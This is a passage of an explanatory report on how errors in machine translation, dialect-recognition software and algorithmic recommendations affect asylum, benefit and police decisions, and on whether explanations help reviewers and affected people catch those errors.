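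ProPublica also asked language professors to compare Google's translations of casual tweets with their own readings. Google translated an Urdu sentence about getting many spankings and also a lot of love from one's parents as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." An officer would notice that something was wrong with this. But in 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. An officer searching for threats would have taken either phrase for one, because both are ordinary phrases that show no sign of mistranslation.

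The manual proves that the agency gave the instruction, but not that any officer wrongly refused a refugee because of it. It covered only people whose spouse or parent already had refugee status, a group of 1,679 in 2017, or about 3% of refugee admissions. USCIS did not tell ProPublica whether officers used the same procedure for other refugees or still used it at all. The agency had also said it would not refuse resettlement based on social media information alone, but a mistranslated post could still make an officer more suspicious of the rest of the file.

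### The Afghan cases and other reports

In 2023, Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases handled by one translator. The figure was the translator's own estimate, and the reporter got it from Ariel Koren, founder of the translators' collective Respond Crisis Translation. Context gives neither the number of cases nor a definition of a problem. People tend to look for a crisis translator after something has gone wrong, so the share among all Afghan applicants was probably lower. Koren recommends human translation, which her organisation provides, although its translators are also well placed to see such errors.

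The estimate also doesn't show who used the software. In the individual cases that Context describes, applicants and lawyers used it, not officials. One applicant, a Brazilian man given the pseudonym Carlos, cannot read or write. He completed his asylum papers in a California detention centre by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, found that the form sent to the court had reversed sentences and the wrong names for his city and state. She thinks these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get released. Both knew the papers at first hand, so their account of the errors is good evidence, but the link to the rejections is Zuza's inference.

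In 2017, a Kansas highway patrol trooper used Google Translate to ask a Mexican man in Spanish for consent to search his car. ProPublica reports that a federal judge threw out the evidence because the man had not fully understood the trooper's commands and questions. None of the asylum reports contains a comparable finding that a mistranslation changed the outcome.

Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, collected press reports, including one about a 2023 British Home Office questionnaire with more than 50 questions. Refugees had to answer in English within 20 working days or risk having their claims withdrawn, and the Home Office recommended online translation tools to those who had difficulty. Such a policy can put an unchecked translation at the start of the file, and an official may later compare it with the interview. News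 reports can't show how often the two appear to contradict each other.

### What is known about current translation software

Translation software has improved since most of these cases, but in its most recent assessment, *Kosten für Sprachmittlung im Bundesministerium des Innern* (2026), the German government said that translation quality was still limited and that professional translators usually had to check the texts. It was responding to members of the AfD party, who had asked why ministries did not save money by using AI in place of interpreters and claimed that software could now handle even demanding local dialects. The government saw no prospect of large savings for now because of poor quality, especially in rare languages. BAMF alone spent €58.5 million on interpreting and translation in 2025. However, the government gave no test results, and the federal police have been building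 their own translation tool, "Babelfisch", since 2025.

Wang argues that better fluency makes each remaining error more dangerous because users are less likely to notice it. The results of the museum experiment on Spanish messages fit this argument. But better software also makes fewer errors, and no published study appears to have measured how many it still introduces into asylum files or how many of those change a decision.

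### How Germany's dialect-recognition system works

Since 2017, BAMF has also used software, the Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS), to assess how applicants speak and help officials establish where they come from. Juliane Beck describes the system in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) and notes that no other country actively uses such technology. The Bundesregierung gives further details in two answers to parliament, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022) and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2023).

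DIAS gives the official a finding to accept or reject, so the official is in much the same position as a reviewer, even though DIAS does not recommend granting or refusing asylum. The procedure has five steps.

1. BAMF takes a speech sample if an applicant over 14 has no identity documents, or has documents that look forged or improperly obtained. A member of staff enters the file number and personal number, as in BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022), and dials an internal telephone number. The applicant then describes a picture in their mother tongue for two to three minutes.
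2. The software compares the sounds and syntax of the recording with statistical models of five Arabic dialect groups (Maghrebi, Levantine, Egyptian, Iraqi and Gulf), Dari and Farsi. It produces probabilities, such as 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. For speech outside these groups, it reports another language or dialect.
3. The report goes into the file before the asylum interview, and the official uses it to prepare questions about the applicant's origin. If it conflicts with what the applicant has stated, the official has to raise the conflict and let the applicant respond.
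4. The official weighs the report together with the other evidence. According to Beck, BAMF cannot say precisely how much the report counts in the final decision.
5. If serious doubts remain after the interview, the official can, in exceptional cases, request an analysis by a linguist, who works from a new recording. BAMF has commissioned such analyses since 1998, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018).

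### Recognition rates and who measured them

| Language | Date | Reported recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic dialects | 2017–2020 | About 80% |
| Arabic dialects | August 2022 | About 85% |
| Arabic dialects | November 2023 | About 87% |
| Dari and Farsi | August 2022 | 73.07% |
| Pashto | August 2022 | 77.7% |

The Arabic figures come from what the government calls "overall tests". It does not name the tester or describe the recordings, so outsiders can't check the authorities' figures. BAMF dropped Pashto in April 2023. When Beck wrote in 2026, BAMF's stated rate for dialects was "up to 85%", which is lower than the 2023 figure and, taken literally, only an upper limit. A university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the results remain unpublished.

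When members of the German parliament asked for the error rate for each dialect, the government replied in 2022 that none existed because DIAS only gives a hint about origin. A hint can still be wrong, and an overall error rate for Arabic can hide large differences between dialects. BAMF had trained the Levantine Arabic model on 6,680 recordings, the Iraqi Arabic model on 1,158 and the Dari model on 614.

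### How many mismatches fall on truthful applicants

Suppose DIAS tests 10,000 applicants, 5% of whom misstate their origin. Suppose also that it wrongly contradicts 13% of the truthful applicants and misses 13% of the others. Using 13% for both error rates is a simplification, because an 87% recognition rate does not by itself determine either one.

| | Report conflicts with stated origin | Report fits stated origin | Total |
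|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1,235 | 8,265 | 9,500 |
| Misstating origin | 435 | 65 | 500 |
| Total | 1,670 | 8,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,670 applicants whose reports conflict with their stated origin, 1,235 (74%) have told the truth, even though the software is right 87% of the time. This is because truthful applicants are so much more numerous that those the software wrongly flags outnumber the untruthful applicants it correctly flags.

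A conflict still raises the chance that an applicant has misstated their origin from 5% to 26%, so a reviewer has good reason to ask about it but little reason to disbelieve the answer. Most conflicts would involve applicants who had misstated their origin only if more than 13% of all applicants had done so. At the 73.07% rate for Dari and Farsi, with the other assumptions unchanged, about seven in eight conflicts would involve truthful applicants.

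In practice the two error rates will differ. A Lebanese applicant who claims to be Syrian may speak a Levantine dialect that fits both countries, so DIAS could identify the dialect correctly and the false claim could still go undetected. A truthful Syrian from near the Iraqi border may speak like people across it, and a correct identification would count against him.

Nobody has established the true share of false claims either. According to the Bundesregierung's 2023 answer, 19% of reports in the first half of that year did not support the applicant's statements. This is fairly close to the 16.7% predicted in the example, but it doesn't confirm the example's 5% share of false claims. With 13% errors in both directions, the reported 19% would imply that about 8% of applicants misstated their origin, and 63% of the conflicts would still involve truthful people. The figure would also be 19%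 if every applicant told the truth and the software wrongly contradicted 19% of them.

As another rough comparison, *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that BAMF's analysis of applicants' phones contradicted their stated identity in about 3% of cases. But 73% of phone analyses in the first half of 2023 gave no usable result, so the real share could be higher.

The figures by nationality are another reason not to treat conflicts as a measure of dishonesty. In 2021, 8.7% of reports on Yemeni applicants failed to support their statements. In the first half of 2022, the figure was 72.2%. Dishonesty among Yemeni applicants is unlikely to have risen eightfold within months. The jump might be due to a change in the software or a very small number of cases. The government withheld percentages only for groups of fewer than ten, so 72.2% could mean 13 people out of 18.

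### Why listening does not settle the matter

An official who doubts the report but knows no Arabic can't check it by listening to the applicant in the interview, because they can't tell Gulf from Levantine speech and the interpreter's German doesn't convey the dialect. Replaying the recording that the software analysed doesn't help for the same reason. The report's percentages don't help either, because they don't identify the words or sounds that led to the result.

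An interpreter who can translate a dialect cannot necessarily establish where a speaker grew up. Beck points out that applicants may speak a minority or mixed dialect, or may have changed the way they speak after years in several countries. A linguist can take this history into account and is the most obvious independent check. Yet BAMF obtains linguists' analyses only in exceptional cases, and the government does not count them. It therefore has no published comparison between the linguists' conclusions and the software's, although its files should contain the material for one.

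The official can still look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the applicant speaks. Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, suggests asking about the applicant's birthplace, the parents' nationality, attempts to obtain documents and access to rights reserved for citizens. The answers would also be more directly relevant to nationality, which is a legal status, because a dialect indicates at most where someone has lived.

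### The authority's case and the objections

According to Manzotti, the government argues that DIAS checks origin early, gives officials additional evidence, speeds up the procedure and reduces fraud. Officials also make serious mistakes without it. Franco A., a German far-right extremist, obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian, and BAMF introduced DIAS in 2017 amid the resulting scandal. The government maintains that a DIAS result can neither prove nor disprove an applicant's origin, and that officials treat it as one indication among several.

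Linguists question whether the language categories are distinct enough for the software to tell apart. Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied most of BAMF's training data. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he calls drawing clear lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", though he adds that he is no expert on these languages. His objection is stronger for Iranian Persian and Dari, which are varieties of the same language, than for Pashto, which is a separate one.

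Manzotti's main legal objections concern timing and the standard of proof. She doubts that officials can see the report before hearing the applicant's full account without being prejudiced by it. Research on anchoring makes her concern plausible, though she offers no measurements from BAMF. She also objects that BAMF uses DIAS unless an applicant's nationality is beyond doubt, yet accepts evidence from software that is often wrong. The government could reply that the report is only a hint and doesn't need to meet the standard required of proof, but that holds only if officials give a conflicting report no more weight than a 26% chance deserves.

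There is very little evidence on whether they do. AlgorithmWatch states that DIAS has strongly influenced some people's cases, but describes none of them. Beck reports that BAMF gives its staff no specific training on automation bias or selective adherence, which creates a risk but doesn't show that either has occurred. The closest account from inside the authority concerns phone data. Stephan Scheel, a sociologist who spoke to BAMF staff anonymously, told Mrkaja that interviewers deliberately tried to intimidate applicants and entangle them in contradictions. If some interviewers treat a conflicting DIAS result in the same way, a software error could lead to a confused answer that they would read as a sign of lying.

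The European Union Agency for Asylum plans a similar language-detection tool as part of a ten-year project. Manzotti expects border authorities to use it during pre-entry screening, which must finish within seven days, while analysis by linguists would probably come only later in the asylum procedure. A wrong result could help send an applicant into a border procedure with fewer safeguards before any asylum interview.

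## When the affected person cannot read or dispute the decision

The affected person may still catch an error that the reviewer missed. A mistranslation can mislead both the software and the reviewer, but the woman who applied for housing benefit knows that the €1,200 was a loan, and the Afghan applicant knows what he wrote in Dari.

People affected by automated decisions are an incomplete safeguard against errors. A person who wrongly receives a benefit has little reason to report it, and someone who sees only her own case can't tell whether the software treats her nationality worse than others. People also dispute correct decisions, out of need or because they misunderstand the rules. Affected people therefore have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, as reviewers do, but their suspicions can change a decision only if they object.

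### From a wrong decision to an objection

The notice has to reach her, which it may not if she has moved or if the office puts it in an online mailbox with Dutch instructions. She has to understand that the office has refused her claim and why, then compare those reasons with what she knows to recognise the error. She also needs to know who hears objections and by what deadline, and she has to state her objection in a language the office accepts. Even if the office accepts Tigrinya, it may run her letter through the same translation software and again read that her cousin "paid" her.

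The figures in the next table are invented. The table starts with 100 wrong decisions in each of two groups, and each row shows how many people reached that stage.

| Step | People who read the office's language well | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 100 | 100 |
| Receives the notice | 95 | 90 |
| Understands it | 80 | 40 |
| Recognises the error | 60 | 30 |
| Knows the remedy | 50 | 15 |
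| Submits an objection the office accepts | 45 | 6 |

In both groups, 75% of the people who understand the notice recognise the error, but the first group submits 45 objections and the second submits only 6.

Suppose the office made 1,000 decisions about each group, with 100 errors in each, and nobody objected to a correct decision. The first group would submit 45 objections and the second 6, so the objection rates would be 4.5% and 0.6%. A manager who took these for error rates would think the software worked very well for people who can't read its notices, although its error rate is 10% for both groups. The second group would submit 45 objections only if the software got 750 of its 1,000 decisions wrong. The share of objections that succeed doesn't reveal the problem either. If the office upholds every objection, both groups have a 100% success rate, but 55 errors remain uncorrected in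 the first group and 94 in the second.

If translating the notices let the second group understand them as often as the first, the office would still receive only about 11 objections from that group, because many people would still not know the remedy or would be unable to write an acceptable objection. If the office also accepted objections in any language, and the second group then wrote acceptable ones as often as the first, the number would rise to about 26.

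In reality, the same people tend to pass or fail several steps. A claimant with a bilingual daughter or a legal adviser may manage all five, while a neighbour without such help may not even open the letter. The few objections from the second group would then come mostly from people with help, so the office would learn little from them about everyone else's cases. To learn how often it makes mistakes in those cases, an office has to record people's languages and recheck a random sample of undisputed decisions.

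### What Swedish jobseekers could learn from their letters

Someone who can easily read the notice may still miss an error in it. Berman (2024), in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, examined how Sweden's public employment service explained decisions about Prepare and Match, a programme that offers jobseekers training or guidance from a provider they choose. The service launched the programme in 2020 with software that recommends whom to admit. Berman compared the standard wording of the decision letters with official reports and with information the agency had emailed him.

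In its letter to people it admitted, the agency wrote that it had compared their information with statistics to assess how near they were to the job market, and that a supervisor at one of the programme's providers would help them best. It also listed the four main factors in the assessment, which in Berman's example are the length of current unemployment, earlier unemployment, city of residence and working time. The agency gave people it turned down a written statement only if they asked for one, and they learned from it that they were too near to the job market or too far from it.

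The letters named the factors but not their values. If the agency had mistakenly recorded eighteen months of unemployment instead of eight, the jobseeker would have read the same words. She could not tell whether a factor had counted for or against her, or how close she had come to a different result. Berman points out that a reader could also take "near" geographically, which would be an understandable mistake with "city of residence" on the list.

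When an explanation doesn't say how a fact affected the decision, readers can sometimes work it out from general knowledge. In Berman's example, someone who learns that being unemployed for a month contributed to the finding that she is too near to the job market can guess the connection. But a 45-year-old who has been unemployed for a year can't tell which way her age or her time out of work counted. She may guess wrongly and believe that she has understood.

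For comparison, Berman quotes a model letter from Sweden's social insurance agency about a cut in disability compensation. The agency states that the person has worked 24 hours a week since a given month, which is more than half-time, and that it therefore considers her ability to work significantly improved. She can reply that the hours are wrong or that the agency drew the wrong conclusion from them.

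### Where the letters departed from the actual process

The employment service's software first estimated a person's chance of finding work within six months. It used a neural network trained on 1.1 million past profiles, with 26 pieces of personal information and data about the person's postal area. It then combined this chance with how long the person had been unemployed and used thresholds to sort people into three groups: too near, suitable and too far.

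The agency set the thresholds partly to control how many people entered the programme and adjusted them from time to time, but the letters did not mention this. A jobseeker could lose a place because the agency had moved a threshold, even though nothing about her had changed. She would read only that she was too far from the job market, and would have no reason to ask about the threshold.

The list of factors was also unreliable. The length of unemployment always came first, although the agency introduced the list with "in your case". The software ranked the other factors with LIME, a method that builds a simple model to approximate the complex one for similar cases. The approximation can be inaccurate, and LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. Here it also explained only the estimated chance of finding work, not the final result.

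Berman shows how this could lead someone to read a reason backwards. A 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks has an estimated 40% chance of finding work, which makes him too near to the job market. Suppose his age lowered that estimate considerably. The letter lists age among the factors behind the decision, so he will conclude that his age helped to make him "too near", when it did the opposite. If he objects that employers reject people of 50, he is making a point that the software's estimate already includes.

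The evidence that the letters did not match the process is strong, because it comes largely from the agency's own documents. The letters' effect on appeals is an inference, because Berman did not interview jobseekers, count wrong decisions or compare appeal rates. He also studied the first version of the programme, which the agency replaced in April 2023.

### Plain wording is not enough

Berman drafted an alternative letter, in which the agency explains that software estimates the jobseeker's need for support from many factors, that the agency's current admission criteria divide people into three groups, and that the caseworker agrees with the result. He left out the list of factors because he did not trust it. His letter is plainer and more accurate, but it still contains no fact about the jobseeker that she could dispute.

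He recommends a simpler statistical model to supply such facts reliably. The agency could then write, for example, that a long period of unemployment had added five points to the person's need for support and that a good local labour market had taken off three. A simpler model need not be less accurate. In the agency's tests, the neural network was right 68% of the time, a simple linear model 66%, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models 74%.

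The housing claim shows how plain wording, truth and specificity can come apart.

| Possible reason in the notice | Plain? | True to the process? | Lets her find the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your income is above the limit." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Your payments suggest undeclared work." | Yes | No | No |
| "Variable INC3 exceeded the threshold for household type 2." | No | Yes | No |
| "We counted three payments of €400 from your cousin as earnings." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

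Even a perfect Tigrinya translation would not fix the first three. She could answer only the fourth with "That was a loan", but she can't read it in Dutch.

### When an explanation persuades people to accept the advice

Public bodies often give explanations to win people's trust, and trust can discourage an objection. The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses reports of trade fraud, such as fake web shops, and advises some people not to file a report. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) reports two survey experiments with a mock version of the tool. All participants saw the same recommendation, followed by a randomly assigned explanation, and then decided whether to file a report.

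The first experiment, with 717 participants, tested explanations of how the algorithm works, of why it made the particular recommendation, and of both. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation, according to the journal version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025). The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, added instructions on how to get the desired result, which Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues describe as having a "limited but real effect" on trust.

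Accounts of the first experiment differ on whether the type of explanation matters. In Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, Nieuwenhuizen states that giving a reason for the specific decision had a substantial effect, while describing the procedure had only a small one. In the journal article, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues report little variation between the types and suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an office could gain trust with a reason that nobody can check.

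The university also reports that before Nieuwenhuizen rewrote the police tool's explanations, 72% of people it advised against filing a report still filed one. In the experiment, 9.4% of people given a specific reason did. The 72% appears to come from actual users of the tool, so the difference between the two figures is not a measured effect of the new wording.

Whether such a fall is good depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the tool advises 100 people not to report and is wrong about ten of them, and that people ignore it equally often whether it is right or wrong. If 72% ignore it, about seven of the ten real victims file a report. If 9.4% ignore it, about one does. At the lower rate, the police receive about 56 fewer unnecessary reports, but about six more frauds go unreported.

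These people have become less ready to reject the advice and no better at telling when it is wrong. The experiments could not show whether explanations also improve people's ability to spot wrong advice, because everyone saw the same recommendation. Some of the new reasons might help. One is that the customer has not waited long enough before reporting, which he can check against the order date. Another is that the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy. A customer whom the shop has just cheated can't check that list, and may start to doubt his own experience.

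People who struggle with Dutch may not get as far as the explanation. The Dutch government acknowledges in its algorithm register that the tool works in Dutch and can be difficult for people who have trouble with language. The police had the research organisation TNO study how understandable the tool was, and followed its recommendations on wording and design. Clearer wording helps people who read some Dutch, but not those who read none. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, concludes that the same information cannot serve every group, although the groups it refers to are citizens, regulators and journalists, not speakers of different languages.

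### Asking a chatbot about the remedy

A person who can't work out from the notice what to do may ask a chatbot in the language she knows best. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules chatbots describe when the question doesn't name a country. They gave four American and three Chinese models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Mandarin and under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed. A second annotator rechecked 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

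| Instructions and models | English prompts answered with US rules | Mandarin prompts answered with Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| No added instructions, American models | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| No added instructions, Chinese models | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Instruction to give only one answer, all models | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Most of the remaining answers compared several countries or stayed general. All seven models leaned towards China when prompted in Mandarin and towards the United States when prompted in English. The study can't show why, since providers may add hidden instructions.

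A Mandarin speaker in Rotterdam who asks how to contest a benefit refusal could therefore get the procedure and deadline of a country she has left. If the answer sounds fluent and confident, she may stop looking and miss the Dutch deadline. This harm is plausible, but Wang and Suresh did not measure whether anybody noticed a wrong answer, relied on it or lost an appeal. They tested only English and Mandarin, and their prompts gave no clue to the user's location. Someone who names the Netherlands or uploads the notice provides that clue, and Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the location when it is missing.

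### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions about them by solely automated means, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12 requires the organisation to provide this information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, "using clear and plain language".

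The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested she was creditworthy.

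The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The Court adds in its press release that she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. A mathematical formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand why it was made.

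By that standard, "Your income is above the limit" is too little, and the Swedish letters would probably also fall short because they left out the thresholds. But the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and a Swedish caseworker formally makes the decision. A person's involvement does not always remove the right, since the Court had already ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score counts as an automated decision where another company draws strongly on it. It is still debatable how much a benefits reviewer would have to contribute for a case to fall outside the rule.

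Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make using output from most kinds of high-risk AI system. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. To use this right, she has to know or suspect that the authority used AI. The UK Home Office, for example, does not tell asylum applicants when it does so. EU administrative law also has an older duty to give reasons, so that people can challenge decisions and courts can review them. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, written when the AI Act was still a draft, calls this duty a useful starting point that leaves several questions about AI unanswered.

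None of the three articles requires an explanation in the person's own language. "Clear and plain language" in Article 12 refers to style. A lawyer could argue that a Dutch text is not intelligible to someone who can't read Dutch. The Court's concern with effective objections would support that argument, but the point did not come up in CK's case. In their 2018 transparency guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities call for translation when an organisation targets speakers of other languages. It is debatable whether a city office "targets" every resident who claims a benefit.

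Laws on particular procedures can go further. The EU's 2013 Asylum Procedures Directive required authorities to tell applicants without a legal adviser the result and how to challenge a refusal, in a language they understood or could reasonably be expected to understand. It did not expressly require a translation of the full reasons. An applicant could therefore learn in Dari that the authority had rejected his claim and how to appeal, but be unable to read the reasons and check them for mistakes.

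## How explanations help or hinder error detection in experiments

If an explanation gives the claimant nothing to dispute, the reviewer has nothing to check either. In experiments testing whether better explanations help people reject wrong advice, some explanations helped, others made the advice more convincing whether it was right or wrong, and several had no measurable effect on decision quality. The effect depends largely on whether the explanation points the reader to something that could prove it false.

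### Two explanations of one wrong refusal

In a third invented case, a man applies for income support. He earns €1,350 a month, and the limit is €1,600. His March payslip also shows what he has earned since January, €4,050. The software takes this total for his monthly wage and recommends a refusal. The reviewer might see either of these explanations:

- "A comprehensive assessment of the applicant's employment and finances shows stable earnings well above the level at which support is appropriate."
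- "Monthly wage: €4,050 (March payslip, page 12). Limit: €1,600."

The first explanation sounds more considered, but the reviewer would have to go through the whole file to test it, without knowing which document to doubt. With the second explanation, he opens page 12, finds €4,050 under "total this year" and €1,350 under "March", and can reject the refusal within a minute.

The second explanation works because it has five properties, and it could lose any one of them separately.

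| Property | Meaning | How the second explanation could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It gives the reasons that actually produced the decision | The software refused because of his savings, but the screen shows his wage |
| Relevance | It concerns this person's case | It describes how the scheme treats wages in general |
| Completeness | It includes everything that affected the result | The software also counted his partner's pay |
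| Intelligibility | The reader understands its language and terms | It calls the wage "variable W2" |
| Checkability | The reader can compare its claims with independent evidence | Page 12 is missing from the file |

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, contrast faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the system's reasoning, with plausibility, which is how well it matches human intuition. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is useless to a reviewer looking for errors. A faithful explanation of a wrong decision will often look wrong, which helps the reviewer notice the error.

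Even the second explanation can fail if the reviewer can't read the document's language. If the man worked for a Greek employer, a reviewer who knows no Greek could still find the figure €4,050 on page 12, but couldn't read the heading above it, which is the only sign of the mistake. The reviewer would probably take the figure as proof that the software was right.

### When a check is worth the effort

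Reviewers can't check everything, so they have to choose. A simple account of the choice is that a person checks when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p × r × V > C

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the decision is wrong, r is the chance that the check would reveal the error, V is the value to the reviewer of catching an error, and C is the effort the check takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they could gain.

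Suppose the reviewer thinks that one refusal in ten is wrong and would spend two hours to catch one. With the first explanation, searching the file takes 20 minutes and succeeds half the time. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 120, or 6 minutes, so he doesn't search. With the second, the check takes one minute and succeeds nine times in ten. The expected benefit is 10.8 minutes, so he opens page 12. If he needed a translator and 45 minutes to read the payslip, he would skip the check.

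Reviewers don't do this calculation in practice, but it separates two effects an explanation can have. A page reference lowers C and raises r, while confident wording lowers p. If the explanation persuaded the reviewer that only one refusal in a hundred was wrong, the benefit of the one-minute check would fall to 1.08 minutes, barely more than the time it takes, and he would hardly bother even with that check.

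Many common explanations, such as the lists of most important factors in the Swedish jobseekers' letters, do little to improve C or r. Fok and Weld, cited by Pafla and colleagues, argue that such lists may hint at which facts mattered but typically don't let a person verify the recommendation.

### Explanations that people barely read

If people read explanations only when the effort seems worthwhile, they should skim those they don't expect to change anything. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this behaviour by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, when they set out to compare explanation formats and assumed that everyone would read the explanations.

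The analysis covers 283 lay participants, who each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, based on grades, family background and debts. They made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then predicted again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw which facts had most influenced it, shown as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

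Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to pick the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who received this test, 87% missed it. The researchers acknowledge that this figure exaggerates the problem because they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed.

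The timings are better evidence. People took about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Deciding faster is sensible if agreement means the answer is probably right. But a reviewer and software can also agree because the same mistranslated letter misled both, and then the reviewer gives the least attention to the explanation that might expose the error.

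When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. If keeping one's first answer counts as rejecting the advice, these figures give the hit rate, false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) for disagreements. The other two rows show the results with text explanations.

| Group | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
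|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants and formats | 66% | 52% | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Text, new to AI | 27% | 23% | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Text, experienced with AI | 63% | 49% | 0.36 | −0.15 |

People who were new to AI deferred to the text explanations in about three quarters of disagreements, almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. They spent about four times as long on the texts as on a prediction with no explanation, so reading time alone is a poor sign of checking. The subgroup figures are descriptive, and the researchers did not test whether the two text groups differed in sensitivity.

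Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's prediction to 72.3% afterwards. The AI alone scored 73%, so its advice helped participants but they did not outperform it. They could not have determined from the screen who was right, because the explanation repeated data they already had and the outcome lay in the student's future.

### Recognising a bias without correcting it

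An explanation can be faithful, clear and worth reading, and still fail to improve a decision. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked people to estimate how many dots an image contained. The images had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the minute allowed. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again.

The algorithm counted the dots in three small patches and scaled the average up to the whole image. Its estimates were much too low because it always took the patches from the edges, while most of the dots were towards the middle. The 1,263 participants were in four groups. The first received only the estimate. The second also saw the patches marked on the image, with a description of the method. The third learned the true number after each round, and the fourth received both the explanation and the true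 number.

| Added to the estimate | Reliance on the algorithm | Accuracy compared with no addition |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Lower | No better, possibly worse |
| True number after each round | Lower | Better |
| Both | Lowest | No significant difference |

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW about the experiment, reports that the explanation did help more people identify the bias. Walter concludes that recognising a poor recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. Someone who sees that the patches come from the sparse edges knows the estimate is too low, but not by how much.

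Rejecting the advice could make people's estimates less accurate. Participants in the group with only an explanation were right to distrust the algorithm, which was biased, but the estimates they made by eye were on average further from the truth than the algorithm's in 13 of the 16 rounds.

The 2022 version, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* by Biermann, Horton and Walter, stated that the explanation "remarkably decreases" performance. The claim is more cautious in the 2025 version because much of the harm disappears when the analysis excludes implausibly low guesses. Biermann and colleagues suspect that the explanation annoyed or confused some participants.

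Another 302 people received both the explanation and the feedback, but half of their images had evenly spread dots, for which the algorithm's estimates were accurate. They followed the algorithm more closely on those images. People can therefore learn where a tool works and where it doesn't, although this part of the experiment can't show whether they learned it from the explanation or the feedback.

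The error in the payslip case is easier to correct than the one in the dots case, because the document that reveals it also contains the right figure. A fraud-risk score is more like the dots case, because a reviewer may learn that the model overestimates the risk for one group and still not know what a particular applicant's score should be.

### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

A wrong recommendation with a simple explanation can mislead even professionals. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression, some with a computer's treatment recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers scored the clinicians' choices against a consensus of experts. The recommendations did not significantly improve the choices. When a wrong recommendation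 came with limited but easily understood information about the reasons, clinicians chose less accurately than they did with no recommendation.

That comparison was with unaided decisions, so part of the harm may come from the wrong advice rather than the explanation. The result is still a reason not to treat intelligibility as a safeguard, because a clinician can understand a short reason immediately and have no better way to test it.

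Pafla and colleagues studied how people judge an AI's answers when the evidence is on the screen. Their 136 participants read short texts, each with a question and an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. One question asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The text gives it as "Khagan", but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the nearby words "posthumously declared" were highlighted. A reader who only glanced at the highlights would see a match with the question and could miss the correct title, which appears in the same sentence.

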